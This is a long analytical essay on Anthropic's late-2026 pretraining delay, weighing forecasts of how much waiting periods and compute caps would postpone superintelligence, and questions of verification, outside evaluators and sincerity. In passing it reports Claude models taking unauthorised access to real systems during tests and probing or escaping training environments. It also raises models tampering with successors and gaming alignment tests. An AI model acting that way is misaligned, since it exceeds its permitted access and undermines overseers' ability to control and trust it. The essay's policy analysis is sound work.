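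How quickly a company catches up depends on where AI's progress comes from. In most simulations by the AI Futures Project, better software accounts for more than half of the progress towards artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly the full range of human abilities), and larger training runs account for less.

Researchers find better algorithms largely by running experiments, which Anthropic has not paused. If the simulations are right, postponing one large run delays the less important source of progress by six weeks and does not slow the search for better algorithms, which matters more. Chips still matter, because in the model a shortage of computing power for experiments limits how fast even a fully automated company can improve its software.

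The figure of two to three days still deserves some scepticism. Only some of the model's parameters rest on data, and the AI Futures Project described the rest as intuitive guesses. In 2025, the model's median date for full coding automation moved three to five years later, mainly because of improvements to the model itself. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, called it the best model of its kind but trusted it less to predict how fast AI would improve itself than when that would begin. Because the same guesses go into every estimate, the model is probably better for comparing one measure with another than for determining whether a measure would buy three days or six.

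That uncertainty matters less because even 42 days would be short compared with the time people said they needed. In September Amodei hoped for an extra year or two. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small requires many years. On 18 November Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, had predicted that AIs might take over within six to twelve months. Three days is less than 2 per cent of six months.

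These figures leave out a reasonable defence of the delay. Amodei said its main purpose was to secure the new model's weights and improve its alignment. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to make the weights harder to steal, it will be safer to train the model in January than in November, even if the delay doesn't postpone superintelligence.

### Fourteen days, or sixty to ninety

Forecasters took more interest in the waiting period, which keeps a new model out of capabilities research for 14 days after training. In the AI Futures model, SAR arrives a median of about two weeks later and TED-AI about four weeks later if Anthropic keeps up the waiting period throughout takeoff (the period in which AI rapidly speeds up its own development). Lifland called this "non-negligible" and saw some value in practising the technique.

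For the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require, the median estimates are about two months for SAR and three and a half to five months for TED-AI. Lifland assumed, generously in his view, that the rule takes effect in January 2027 and applies to every incremental improvement in a model. He thought the longer period was a good first step but wanted it to be even longer.

The waiting period delays TED-AI more than SAR because its effect grows as AI takes over the research. While humans still do much of the work, using a slightly older model slows them only a little. Once AI does all the research, progress may be so fast that a model from two months ago is much worse than the newest one.

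On 2 December, *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) used the same model to estimate how much a waiting period would delay artificial superintelligence (ASI). In the model, an AI is superintelligent when, at virtually all cognitive tasks, its lead over the best humans is twice their lead over the median professional. A 60-day wait delayed ASI by an estimated 126 days, and a 14-day wait by 37.

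Gould and Bostock found that the waiting period would give less control than Amodei suggested when he compared it to a control rod, which slows the reaction in a nuclear reactor. In their simulation, research carries on with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. They concluded that Amodei's current proposals would not provide the extra year or two he had talked about in September. Their numbers fit well with Lifland's, but both sets come from the same model, so the agreement is not independent confirmation.

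By their figures, a 14-day wait delays superintelligence by about 2.6 days for each day of waiting, and a 60-day wait by about 2.1. At the lower rate, delaying superintelligence by a year would take a wait of nearly six months after each new model, or longer if the returns keep falling.

Anthropic also may not keep the shorter wait for as long as Lifland's estimate requires. Parekh (2026), in the technology newsletter *AI*, noted that Amodei presents the company's voluntary steps as experiments, not permanent commitments. If Anthropic stopped waiting just as AI began to do most of the research, it would miss the period when waiting helps most.

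The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel liked the idea of a waiting period but wanted it to start later. According to *Dwarkesh on public model release* (AdamYedidia, 2026), he would count the 60 days only from the model's public release. Patel thinks using a model to build its successor is much riskier than releasing it, even though users may get round the safeguards and do harm. By his reasoning, a company that isn't confident enough to release a model certainly shouldn't use it for self-improvement. Starting the wait at release would lengthen each delay by however long the company tests the model beforehand, but it would also give a company in a hurry a reason to cut that testing short.

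Olle Häggström was much less impressed. In September he had compared Amodei's plan to slowing from 90 km/h to 50 while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. After reading the November essay, he decided that 85 would have been a fairer figure than 50. He supposed that six more generations of Claude would bring AI to the point where Anthropic could no longer stop it, and that the 14-day wait would add a full 14 days for each generation, for a total of 84 days, or less than three months.

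Häggström chose these assumptions to be generous to Anthropic. He thinks six generations may be far too many, and three would give a total of only 42 days. The number could also be higher than six, because Anthropic promised to wait after every model that advances the frontier, and a company that improves its models in small steps would have to wait more often. Twelve steps would give 168 days.

The assumption that nothing happens during the wait is harder to defend. Researchers can still use the previous model, run experiments and prepare the next training run. This continued work explains much of the difference between Häggström's 84 days and the 37 days that Gould and Bostock found for superintelligence, although the two calculations have slightly different endpoints.

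Anthropic's rivals did not promise to wait. If a competitor three months behind keeps going at full speed, it catches up once Anthropic has delayed by three months. After that, more waiting by Anthropic alone does nothing to postpone dangerous AI for the world. The gaps between companies, which Amodei used to show how much Anthropic gives up by delaying, therefore also limit how long one company can postpone dangerous AI by itself.

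Amodei wants the law to require every frontier company to wait the longer period, 60 to 90 days. Häggström, who thinks Anthropic should stop, objected that Amodei would not adopt that wait without a guarantee that competitors would do the same. In Häggström's view, a company on course to destroy the world has to take any chance to delay that outcome, whatever its rivals do.

### Why the forecasters wanted to limit research computing

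The AI Futures Project had published a different proposal on 18 November, twelve days before Amodei's announcement. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) suggested that AI companies disclose how they use their computing power, let an independent auditor check the figures, and then move much of that power away from capabilities research. In the paper's illustration, a company reduces the share of its computing power used for capabilities research from 64 per cent to about 20 per cent, raises the share used to serve customers from 19 per cent to 51 per cent, and also devotes more to safety work.

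They roughly estimated that a cap of 15 per cent, starting in January 2027, would delay the intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. They thought even that delay would probably not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, so governments should use the year to set up something more durable.

| Measure | What arrives later | Estimated delay | Estimate by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
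| Six-week pretraining delay, once | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait throughout takeoff | SAR | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait throughout takeoff | TED-AI | About 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60- to 90-day wait | SAR | About 2 months | Lifland |
| 60- to 90-day wait | TED-AI | 3.5 to 5 months | Lifland |
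| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 15 per cent cap on capabilities research from January 2027 | Intelligence explosion | About a year | Larsen and Dean |

The comparison makes the cap look a little better than it should, because the cap is a far more drastic measure than a 14-day wait. A company that went from 64 to 15 per cent would give up more than three quarters of its capabilities computing for as long as the cap lasted.

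Still, there is good reason to expect a cap to do more than a pretraining delay, because a company that postpones one training run can use the chips for other research. Larsen and Dean's cap would prevent this by counting any work that improves capabilities: training, experiments, preparing data, and running AI models to help with any of these. It also counts work that benefits both safety and capabilities, so a company could not avoid the cap just by calling a project safety research.

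Two days before the announcement, *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) gave another argument for limiting research computing. METR had attributed about 80 per cent of Anthropic's acceleration to help from AI. Tadepalli replied that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more computing power, since they have more ideas to test. Accounting for this reduced AI's share to less than half.

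Tadepalli used a formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, with labour including both human and AI work. In Larsen and Dean's example, a cap cuts research computing from 64 to 15 per cent of the total, which leaves 23 per cent of the original amount. Since 0.23^0.45 is about 0.52, a rough estimate is that research would go at half its former speed, and a year's progress would take nearly two years. The slowdown could be greater, because the AIs doing research also run on the chips that the cap takes away, so labour would fall too.

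The forecasters only weakly preferred caps to waiting periods. On 24 November Lifland and Romeo Dean, who post on LessWrong as elifland and romeo (2026), compared the two there in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*. Under a deployment lag, a company may use only models at least a given number of months old for AI research, or models no more capable than those. Amodei's waiting period is a short deployment lag. They judged caps "similarly good or slightly better", and said they might well change their minds. A cap slows research at once, while a lag has more long-term and structural benefits. Ideally they would have both, but if one proved much easier to get adopted, they would push for that one.

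Anthropic's Evan Hubinger had argued the other way, as elifland and romeo acknowledged. He preferred blocking the internal use of models to moving computing power around. Safety researchers disagreed among themselves, so Anthropic's choice of a waiting period was not simply a rejection of what they wanted.

Lifland disagreed more strongly about the last of the five principles in Amodei's proposed law. This principle would block the training or use of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. Lifland supports giving the government this power, but thinks the science of risk assessment is too immature to avoid contested judgements about when to use the power. A cap on computing power needs fewer such judgements, because an auditor has to decide the hard question of which work counts as capabilities research, but not whether a model is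 safe.

How much time a cap would gain depends on whether AI research needs ever more computing power. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) assumes that algorithms improve only through experiments that use computing power. In its model, halving the growth rate of computing power therefore also halves the growth rate of AI's time horizon, a measure of how long a task AI can complete. The paper acknowledges that this assumption is contestable, because it rules out AI that keeps improving its software ever faster on a fixed supply of chips. The AI Futures Project allows for that possibility, and in some of its simulations, improvements in research taste alone make each doubling of capabilities come faster than the last. In that case, a cap would probably still slow progress, but it might not stop it from accelerating.

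The economist Li Gan raised a different objection, about where the computing power for safety research should come from. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that can take it from customers or from capabilities research. Taking it from customers leaves the dates of new capabilities unchanged. In the model, if developing AI at full speed carried a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe, taking computing power from customers early reduced the chance to 51 per cent. The best rule Gan tested that also cut capabilities research reduced it by less than one percentage point more.

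If that is right, how much a company spends on safety matters far more than how long it delays AI. Anthropic's transfer of over 100 technical staff to safety and security might then achieve more than its six-week delay. But Gan assumes a regulator that limits how long anyone may delay a capability, so we can infer little from the result about the multi-year slowdown Lifland wants.

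## What would have to be true for training to start in January, and who would check?

Training will start in January only if Anthropic is satisfied by then with its progress on alignment and security, but Amodei did not say how much progress would be enough. The passage that StanislavKrym reproduced compares the required standard with the one Anthropic had "at that time" but does not describe either one. It does not mention a test score, a list of security fixes or an outside body that has to agree. Rojas found no public start date more specific than the month.

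The company that wants to train the model therefore also decides whether it is ready to. On LessWrong, the commenter Archimedes asked whether anyone could tell the delay apart from safety-washing, which means claiming credit for caution without exercising any. Anthropic might have just finished pretraining one set of models and been moving its chips to post-training, as it would have done anyway. Another commenter, Jacob Young, expected a whistleblower to come forward if Anthropic used such a public statement as cover for racing ahead. That is plausible for a secret training run, which many employees would notice. A whistleblower would be less help in checking whether Anthropic had met its condition for starting, because an employee would struggle to expose a breach of a standard that the company never published.

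Security would be easier for outsiders to check than alignment. *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) linked to an October Washington Post report that researchers from Cathedral, a security start-up, had got inside Anthropic. If a similar team tried again in January and failed, that would be rough evidence of progress. Nobody can run such a test on the alignment of a model that does not exist yet. Anthropic can only show that its methods work on the models it has, and that it has fixed known faults in how it trains them.

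### How Anthropic ended its earlier pauses

Anthropic had paused and restarted work several times earlier in 2026, with more definite conditions for restarting. It published *Improving our alignment and security efforts* on 31 August 2026, after incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. For several weeks, the company had paused training unreleased models in its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, which are practice tasks with automatic scoring. It resumed most of this training after building a classifier that monitors for attempts to probe or escape the environment. Some environments stayed paused until a person could review them, and others until an improved classifier was ready.

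Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* reported this pause alongside a reassignment of staff, in which each team had to meet security exit criteria before returning to its usual work. Those criteria were part of a separate effort that Anthropic's security team had begun in April, months before the company reported the incidents. They were not the condition for ending the training pause. The security effort moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and some researchers temporarily left pretraining and reinforcement learning to work on safeguards. Most teams had met their criteria by early summer.

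| What Anthropic held back in 2026 | When work could resume |
| --- | --- |
| Changes to its reinforcement learning environments, for about a month from April | When each repaired environment had passed a new review |
| The usual work of reassigned teams, from April | When each team had met its exit criteria |
| Higher-risk environments for unreleased models, for several weeks in summer | When a new classifier was running, or a person had reviewed the environment |
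| Pretraining of the next frontier model, from November | When Anthropic is satisfied with its alignment and security |

Anthropic set all of these conditions and judged for itself whether it had met them. It called the exit criteria "strict" but did not publish them. An outsider with enough access could check whether a classifier was running or an environment had passed its review, but the condition for January includes nothing comparable to check.

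The spring effort also shows how a company's own criteria can leave out something important. Anthropic admitted that the work had overlooked evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all", which is where the incidents it reported on 30 July took place. Human reviewers also dismissed some automated warnings about faulty training environments as false alarms and left those environments in training.

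Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, welcomed the summer pauses as a good first step. But he told Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, that the field needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down". By that standard, the November delay is a small improvement because Amodei gave a minimum length and a provisional end, but it is no easier to verify.

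Anthropic had never promised that the delay would be verifiable. In its August post, the company said that pacing across the industry should be "legible and verifiable", but it described pacing within one company, which includes this delay, as a series of decisions to put safety ahead of speed.

### The rule Anthropic dropped in February

Anthropic used to have a written rule for this situation. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, sorted models into AI Safety Levels, modeled on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens, and required certain safeguards at each level. If Anthropic's models were about to reach a level whose safeguards weren't ready, the company had to pause training until they were, regardless of what its rivals were doing.

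In February 2026 Anthropic removed that bar. It now promises to delay development only if it judges both that it leads the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors kept developing AI. On this argument, a company that stops while it is behind only leaves others to build the most advanced models. But the promise is weakest when the race is close, which is also when companies are most tempted to neglect safety.

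The present delay looks like a voluntary step that the policy allowed but its new clause did not require. When Amodei announced the delay, he did not claim that Anthropic was in the lead, and if, as he remarked, American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, it is hard to say who is. He also attributed the decision to a higher standard of safety, without saying that the risk of catastrophe had become significant. One could still argue that the clause applies, because Anthropic had told investors on 10 November that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research, and Amodei called the present "this most treacherous stretch of the journey".

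The delay is stronger than the clause in one respect, because the condition Amodei announced depends only on Anthropic's own progress, as the old rule did. Under the clause, Anthropic could start training again as soon as a rival overtook it, so delaying long enough would free it to resume. But the old policy set out many of the required safeguards in advance, though it left the highest levels largely undefined. Anthropic has in effect gone back to the old rule for a single model, without publishing the list of safeguards that would let anyone else apply it.

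### What the embedded evaluators can see

In his September plan, Amodei called embedded evaluators, outside assessors with roughly an employee's access, "the key step for verifiability of any pacing commitments".

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why such access matters. Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. By then a misaligned model may already have done harm inside the company, for example by tampering with its successor. Testing only the model also misses much of the risk, which depends on the monitoring and procedures around the model. Apollo has an interest in the idea, since it has been preparing to become an embedded evaluator. But its reasoning applies especially well to January, because before pretraining starts there is no new model to test and an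 assessor has to look at the company itself.

Anthropic started giving METR this kind of access in October. Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and about the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also lists SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators, and mentions early talks with Hugging Face.

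METR publishes its own findings. Anthropic cannot veto them, but it can demand redactions in a few categories fixed in advance. These include customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architectures, according to *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026). METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified.

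These terms are much better than the earlier ones. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, was based only on the company's internal report, and Anthropic could have blocked its publication, though it redacted nothing. For its November assessment, METR could at least say how far its conclusions rested on evidence Anthropic had redacted. If METR reports on the January decision, outsiders may again get a conclusion but have to take much of the evidence on trust.

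How far to trust an outside check depends partly on who pays for it. Anthropic does not pay METR, which accepts no donations from AI companies or their employees, according to the Chinese news report *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (凤凰网, 2026). *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that Anthropic does pay Accenture, and that it said in the same announcement that pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture could survive losing one client, but it has more reason than METR to please Anthropic.

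None of the published terms gives an evaluator a vote on when training starts. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says evaluators can observe models during training, follow the decisions behind them, check that the company keeps its safety commitments and report incidents. It adds that the safety of the models "remains our responsibility".

In September, the newsletter writer SE Gyges argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that METR had too few staff, close social ties to people at AI companies, and no authority that Anthropic could not take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have such ties. Gyges wrote before Anthropic published its terms, and the ban on vetoes answers part of the complaint, but the point about authority still holds. Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks,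 but a bank examiner reports to an agency with legal powers over the bank. If METR objected in January, Anthropic could start training anyway and would damage only its reputation.

METR could at least settle some questions of fact, such as whether a large pretraining run began before January and what changed in the meantime. Outsiders cannot easily settle them alone, because Anthropic considers information about computing power and training too sensitive to publish. Larsen and Dean proposed audited disclosures of computing power, which would help because an auditor could confirm how a company divides its chips without revealing its methods. They argue that such disclosures would also help with pacing based on safety and security requirements.

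OpenAI has gone less far. It signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) was glad that it had chosen credible assessors, but judged that the agreements fell short of Sam Altman's September pledge to give evaluators employee-level access.

### Should evidence of safety decide when training starts?

Even an evaluator with full access and a veto would need a way to decide whether Anthropic was ready. The usual proposal is a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a particular step. The company has to make the case, and it waits if independent reviewers aren't convinced.

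A safety case ties the length of the delay to the alignment or security work, which may take much more or much less time than an arbitrary six weeks. This gives a company that wants to move quickly a reason to do the work well, and it avoids slowing AI development that is already safe. It also fits Amodei's view that careful choices can make the risks "very small". The law he proposes would require companies to assess alignment, monitoring and security risks every time they start training a new frontier model, and would let the government block a run that posed an unacceptable risk. Anthropic could publish such an assessment in January without waiting for Congress.

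Westover, writing for the AI Futures Project, published the case against this approach on 30 November, the same day as Amodei's essay. Westover criticised a version in which companies need a convincing safety case before they deploy a model, and must halt development if auditors reject it. Westover argued that even a perfect test of whether a deployment would do direct harm would not make this a good way to pace development, because companies create other dangers. Thieves could take a company's algorithms or an unreleased model and use them elsewhere. A company that waits for a failed safety case before it slows down may also be unable to stop in time.

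No such box exists. Westover's other main objection is that nobody knows, even in theory, how to show convincingly that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Reviewers would have to rely on contestable judgements while companies pressed them to approve. Westover expects that dangerous models would often pass, and that their developers would carry on much as before "but now with a stamp of approval". Vague standards would also make it easier to favour some companies over others. Reviewers could also hold back a safe model for so long that an adversary builds powerful AI first.

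Westover would start slowing down now, based on the evidence already available, and use the time gained to develop a science of risk assessment. Possible stopgaps include a six-month waiting period, a ban on using any model made after January 2026 for AI research, and a cap on research computing, perhaps at zero.

Some of this criticism doesn't apply to Anthropic's delay. The delay comes before training, well ahead of any deployment, and one of its main purposes is to protect the weights from theft. Westover also thinks that a company shows it is serious by accepting the disadvantages of slowing down today, whereas a promise to stop later is hard to believe. Anthropic has accepted some of those disadvantages. But the objection about judgement fully applies, and it is stronger against the delay than against a formal safety case, because Anthropic has not published an argument that anyone could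 reject.

Ajeya Cotra, who studies risks from advanced AI, had raised a similar doubt about outside evaluators in September. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) thought that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" was premature. An auditor checks a company's claims against an agreed standard, and AI companies do not make claims about losing control of AI that anyone can cleanly confirm or refute. They report scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has made a model safer or only taught it to do well on the tests. Cotra wanted companies to make the evidence itself public, because the field cannot develop standards from private judgements. That conflicts with Anthropic's approach, in which evaluators see the sensitive evidence and the public gets their conclusions.

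Lifland has doubts about the science, but he would still rather let the government block training runs than trust companies to weigh the risks and benefits of their own work, which is what Anthropic will do in January.

Zvi Mowshowitz questioned an assumption behind Amodei's programme, that operational excellence and a moderate amount of caution can make AI acceptably safe. Mowshowitz agreed that carelessness can make the risks much worse and that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems in practice, but he does not think safeguards will do the same for superintelligence. If he is right, Anthropic could fully meet its higher standard and still not be ready to train the models that worry him most.

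Mowshowitz did support one of Amodei's safeguards against bad approvals, which is to keep companies liable for harm they cause through a lack of reasonable care, even if they have complied with every AI law. He called liability vital but insufficient by itself. It would stop a company from using an approved safety case as a complete defence in court. But a lawsuit can only follow the harm, and nobody would be left to sue after the harm he fears most.

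## Did safety researchers think the delay was sincere?

Anthropic published no standard for January, so outsiders had to decide how much to trust the company. Most of the prominent safety writers who responded in the first few days seem to have trusted it. They treated the delay as real and complained that it was too small. Open suspicion came mainly from a few commenters on LessWrong and from critics who had stopped trusting the company well before November.

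People outside Anthropic cannot observe Amodei's motives, but they can ask how a company that only wanted good publicity would have behaved. If a sincere company is three times as likely as a cynical one to take some step, a reader who started at even odds should move to three to one in favor of sincerity after seeing the company take it. If both kinds of company would take the step, it is no evidence of sincerity, even if it was expensive.

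### What each step cost

By this test, the pretraining delay, which made the headlines, is fairly weak evidence. Anthropic loses some of its position in the race, but its other research continues, and OpenAI had lost a similar amount of time that autumn. The commenter Archimedes had also pointed out that the six weeks might fall in a natural gap between training runs, in which case a cynical company could have announced the same delay without losing any time.

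Holding back the releases cost Anthropic money sooner, because it could not sell models it had not launched. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic had accepted "costly delays to both commercial release and internal deployment". But a selfish company might also hold back a model, since Anthropic could face lawsuits if customers used it for a serious cyberattack, and the government had already forced one of Anthropic's models offline.

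The limit on internal deployment is harder to explain by self-interest. Anthropic's staff had to do without full use of a new model while the company tested it further, and the public would probably never have known about the limit if Amodei hadn't mentioned it. That makes it better evidence of sincerity than a public sacrifice would be, though the only evidence that Anthropic imposed the limit is Amodei's word.

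Better protection for the weights is almost no evidence of motive, because the weights are the most valuable thing Anthropic owns and any sensible company would guard them. Roger Dearnaley, who defended Anthropic in the comments on StanislavKrym's post, said this work had long been necessary.

Dearnaley's best evidence was that Anthropic moved more than 100 technical employees to safety and security work, in addition to the dozens who had already moved indefinitely. A company that wanted only the publicity could have hired some new safety researchers and kept its model builders in their jobs. Experienced pretraining and reinforcement learning researchers are scarce, and time they spend on safeguards is taken from making Claude more capable.

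Some reasons for caution remain. "Indefinitely" does not mean permanently, and 100 people are about 2 per cent of the company's more than 5,000 employees. Alignment also has commercial value, since customers want a model that does what they ask.

All these costs are harder to interpret if responsible practices help a company recruit, as Amodei's Race to the Top theory assumes. Caution would then offset some of its own costs, and a cynical company would also have some reason to be cautious. Mowshowitz noticed a related problem. Candidates who want a job at Anthropic know they need to fit its culture, so they may praise a safety practice they don't care much about, which would give other companies an exaggerated idea of how much it helps with recruitment.

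### The timing of the announcement

Lotz (2026) noted in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei's essay appeared less than two weeks after Anthropic's stock market debut. Amodei wrote only that the company had "recently" decided on the delay, and it is not publicly known whether it did so before or after it sold the shares.

The dates he gave do not settle the question. If the delay is exactly six weeks and ends in January, Anthropic must have planned to start training on or after 20 November, the day after its shares began trading. But he said "at least six weeks", so the planned start could have been earlier, and the company may have decided on the delay some time before that.

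Anthropic announced the delay eleven days after the offering, when it already had the $81 billion. A sceptic can object that Anthropic either decided before the offering and announced the delay only once it had sold the shares, or decided afterwards and slowed down only once it had the money. But a company that wanted to impress investors with its caution would have done better to announce the delay before the offering, when a better reputation might have raised the price of the shares.

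Dave Karpf, who often analyzes technology executives' manifestos, had already questioned the financial motives behind Amodei's first pacing essay. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) pointed out on 17 September that Anthropic was winning the AI race, preparing to sell shares and boasting of a $30 trillion market. Those facts are good reason to be suspicious of a slowdown that binds every company, because it tends to preserve the lead of whichever company is ahead when it begins. They are a weaker objection to the November delay, since Anthropic slowed down without requiring its rivals to do the same.

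### The share price and the encryption rumour

The shares rose on the day of the announcement, which made the delay look less like a sacrifice. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported a rise of roughly 7 per cent when the market opened, under a headline saying that the shares had jumped "on the news". They closed up 15.9 per cent at $106.45, according to ABC News.

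The delay probably explains little of this. *Anthropic Shares Rise 15.86% as U.S. Stocks Finish Higher* (EconoTimes, 2026) noted that the shares had already gained about 11 per cent on the previous Friday, before Amodei published his essay. On Monday morning, about three hours before Axios covered the essay, a German market report, *Anthropic-Aktie im Aufwind* (2026), already described the shares as rising. It linked the excitement to a cryptic post by an Anthropic security engineer, which had set off speculation about AI and cryptography.

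Tangermann (2026), in *Anthropic Stock Spiking as Rumors Fly That It's Discovered Something Earth-Shaking*, also thought the cryptography rumours were the main cause of the rise. Anthropic had sold its shares at $83, and they had fallen into the $70s in a wider sell-off of AI companies, so part of the rise was a recovery. The Nasdaq Composite also rose 1.45 per cent on Monday. More than half of Anthropic's gain that day came after the opening, when investors already knew about the delay. The price therefore shows little more than that the delay did not frighten investors much.

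The rumour also suggested another explanation for the delay. Nolan reported that over the weekend AI industry insiders were saying Anthropic had made a significant breakthrough in using AI to defeat encryption, and that many people were alarmed about the security of the internet. Anthropic had not confirmed this, and some experts dismissed parts of it as probably overblown or based on mistaken information. If the rumour had been true, Anthropic might have stopped because it had found something dangerous, and then presented its response to an emergency as good conduct.

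Amodei's denial that an incident had prompted the delay does not quite rule out the rumour, because a discovery is not strictly an incident. But the encryption research Anthropic published later the same day was much less dramatic than the rumour. *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026) reports that unreleased Claude models had found a theoretical attack on encryption standards designed to resist quantum computers. The attack would itself need a quantum computer, and it only slightly weakens the mathematics behind two standards. Anthropic said that it poses no real-world risk to today's security.

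That result would not obviously force a company to postpone a training run. Dearnaley suggested a milder connection. As models get better at hacking and cryptography, a thief could do more harm with stolen weights, and the American government has a greater interest in protecting them. That fits Amodei's stated reason for the delay, that Anthropic needed time to secure the weights.

### Would it pay to fake a delay?

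Only five people commented on StanislavKrym's post in the hours after the announcement, but they covered most of the argument about motive. LessWrong readers vote separately on whether a comment is worth reading and whether they agree with it. Dearnaley's defence of Anthropic scored 31 on the first vote and 11 on agreement, while Archimedes' question about safety-washing scored 28 and 2. So readers thought the suspicion was worth raising but were more inclined to agree with the defence. These are small numbers from one forum, and Archimedes' agreement score is hard to interpret because the comment was a question.

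A commenter called Afterimage doubted that Amodei would announce a mostly fake pause, because Anthropic would gain very little from six weeks of secret pretraining and would lose the trust it had left if the secret came out. Jacob Young expected a whistleblower if Anthropic did pretrain in secret, and thought it was worth celebrating that the head of the top AI company had stated his concerns openly.

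Afterimage made an exception for the endgame, when superintelligence is less than a few months away, because a few weeks' lead might then be worth more to Anthropic than its reputation. The argument is therefore a good reason to believe the November delay was sincere, but a much weaker reason to trust a promise that Anthropic would have to keep later, such as waiting before it uses each new model in research.

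Heather A. Cam was the most suspicious of the five. Cam noticed that the delay would end at about the time the new Congress took office, and was "slightly more scared that this is a fake out". Other readers mostly disagreed, giving the comment an agreement score of minus 9. The worry had some basis, because Anthropic had reason to look responsible in January. Johnson wrote that a backlash against AI had partly defined the midterm elections earlier that month, and that the House Democratic leader had promised to make AI regulation a top priority.

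But Amodei was open about wanting to influence Congress, since much of the essay proposes a law. The timing also creates a problem for him. If Anthropic starts its largest training run in January, the legislators he has asked for strict rules will just be beginning work, and they may well ask what changed during the six weeks.

Some people doubt Amodei simply because they think anyone who really believed that AI might kill everyone would stop building it. Dearnaley replied that Amodei has repeatedly put the chance of doom at around 15 to 25 per cent. Suppose he thinks things have about an 80 per cent chance of going well if Anthropic develops AI quickly, but only 60 per cent if someone else does. Then stepping aside would double the chance of disaster from 20 to 40 per cent, so someone who sincerely feared disaster would carry on. Dearnaley made up the 60 per cent for the example, though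 Amodei did once work closely with Sam Altman and seems to have left without much confidence in him.

Afterimage replied that Amodei probably thinks the danger is much smaller than that, possibly under 1 per cent, if Anthropic gets to superintelligence first with him in charge. This belief would make him more determined to win, and he could hold it sincerely. Proof that he means what he says would therefore not reassure people who think he is badly wrong about how safe Anthropic would be.

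### The list of costly decisions

In the essay, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had many times given up revenue or substantial parts of its lead for its mission. As evidence, he linked to his October reply to Nathan Calvin of the policy group Encode, who had asked what Anthropic was now and listed nine reasons for asking.

Calvin had complained on 19 October that Anthropic's response to the row over its draft bill was "still not really engaging with the heart" of the matter. Amodei posted his reply on X early on 21 October, and it had more than 800,000 views by that afternoon, according to Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*. He thanked Calvin, said that something would be wrong if a company of Anthropic's size did not get harsh criticism almost every day, and produced a list of his own. He argued that in the past year Anthropic had made nine decisions that helped safety and cost it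 commercially:

- supporting California's SB 53 and other state laws when AI regulation was unpopular
- putting very strict biological safeguards on its models
- holding back its Mythos models
- publishing his essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*
- its clash with the US Department of War
- supporting export controls
- refusing to sell to companies under Chinese control
- publishing long reports on its models and their risks
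- contributing 5 per cent of its stock to a public benefit fund

The Mythos decision is the closest precedent for the November delay. Anthropic had the Mythos models in February but limited them to a small group of partners working on cyber defence until June, when it had stronger safeguards against cyberattacks and made them generally available. Amodei estimated that Anthropic had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result. In one way this was a bigger sacrifice than the November delay, because Anthropic had a finished product and chose not to sell it widely. By October, Constantin added, Anthropic was saying that a Chinese model, GLM-5.3, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting security flaws.

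The biological safeguards also put Anthropic at a visible disadvantage. Amodei said that biologists joke about how strict they are, and that rivals sometimes use them as a selling point against Anthropic. He said the company had seen and blocked possible attempts to use its models for bioweapons.

Amodei agreed that Anthropic could have handled three items on Calvin's list better: the draft bill, its letter to Congress about Claude's hacking incidents, and its comment that "you can't do safety from second place". He defended the chip team, the computing deals, and the use of AI in research as ordinary business that predated his call for pacing. He also defended the February change to Anthropic's safety policy, saying the company needed flexibility.

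Calvin could accept every item on Amodei's list and keep his main worry, because the two lists mostly cover different things. Most of Amodei's items are things Anthropic gave up or risked, while half of Calvin's concern how fast the company is moving. A company can lose a good deal of revenue to safety and still spend far more on speeding up its research.

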